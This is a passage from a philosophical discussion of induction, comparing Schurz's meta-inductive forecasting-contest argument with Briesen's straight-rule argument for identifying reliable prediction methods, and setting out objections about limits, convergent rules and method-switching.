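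Schurz also concedes that this supports only what he calls weak generalizations, which cover a period that people can test. "All ravens are black" is an example, if it means the next thousand years or so. A claim meant for all time, such as "Salt dissolves in water", would need a further inference to the best explanation, which he doesn't try to justify here.

For the same reason, forecasting contests can support only Reichenbach's practical limits. To show how they can, Schurz divides a sequence into blocks of, say, 100 patients and has the methods forecast the frequency in each block. The theorem still applies, but each block counts as one round. With four methods (K = 4), 400 patients make only four rounds (n = 4), so √(K/n) is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

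### Counting only hits and misses

Briesen thinks all this machinery is unnecessary. In his proposal, the straight rule doesn't combine forecasts. It only estimates how often each method is right. Call a method reliable if its limiting success rate is above some threshold, such as 0.8. His argument is then:

1. Either some method of predicting events is reliable, or none is.
2. If one is, someone who applies the straight rule to its record will find its limiting success rate in the long run, and so identify it as reliable.
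3. If none is, no procedure will find one.
4. So if any procedure finds a reliable method, the straight rule does.

This repairs the step where the clairvoyant caused trouble, because she is now one of the methods to be found, and the third premise is true by definition. Briesen then applies the rule to the methods people use and concludes that scientific ones have the best records. This part depends on experience, as Schurz's second step does.

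The definition excludes some useful methods. A forecaster whose success rate swings between 0.81 and 0.99 forever has no limiting success rate, so it doesn't count as reliable. Briesen suggests requiring only that the rate eventually stay within 0.09 of some value, in this case 0.9.

Briesen admits that the objections about the long run and about rival convergent rules also apply here. They harm the new argument at least as much as the old one, because the new argument's second step requires a verdict on science now, and a convergent rule can favour astrology for any finite time before it starts following observed frequencies. Briesen's defence is that the straight rule is simpler and more fundamental than its rivals. That kind of simplicity didn't help Reichenbach choose among convergent rules, and it's hard to see why it would help more when the rules are applied to the track records of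 prediction methods.

Finding the reliable methods also doesn't settle which one to follow. Suppose six methods take turns being wrong, the first in rounds 1, 7, 13 and so on, the second in rounds 2, 8, 14 and so on. Each has a limiting success rate of 5/6, so all six are reliable. But someone might always follow the method with the best record so far, choosing the lowest-numbered one when several are tied. That person follows the first method in round 1, the second in round 2, and so on, and is wrong every time.

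Briesen can avoid this with a rule that Schurz discusses, changing methods only when another is ahead by a fixed margin. In the example, the records never differ by more than one error, so with a margin of 0.05 the follower stops switching after twenty rounds and is then right five times in six. More generally, if there are finitely many methods and all their success rates have limits, such a follower eventually settles on a method whose long-run success rate is within the margin of the best. If the success rates don't have limits, the follower has no such protection, but Schurz's combiner does.

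Briesen counts it as an advantage that his approach also covers laws, since one can ask what share of a method's proposed laws turned out to be false. But nobody can observe that a law holds for all time, only that nobody has refuted it yet. A method that proposes vague or rarely tested laws would therefore have an excellent record. A fair comparison with physics also depends on how much each law predicts and how severely people have tested it, which a count of hits and misses leaves out.
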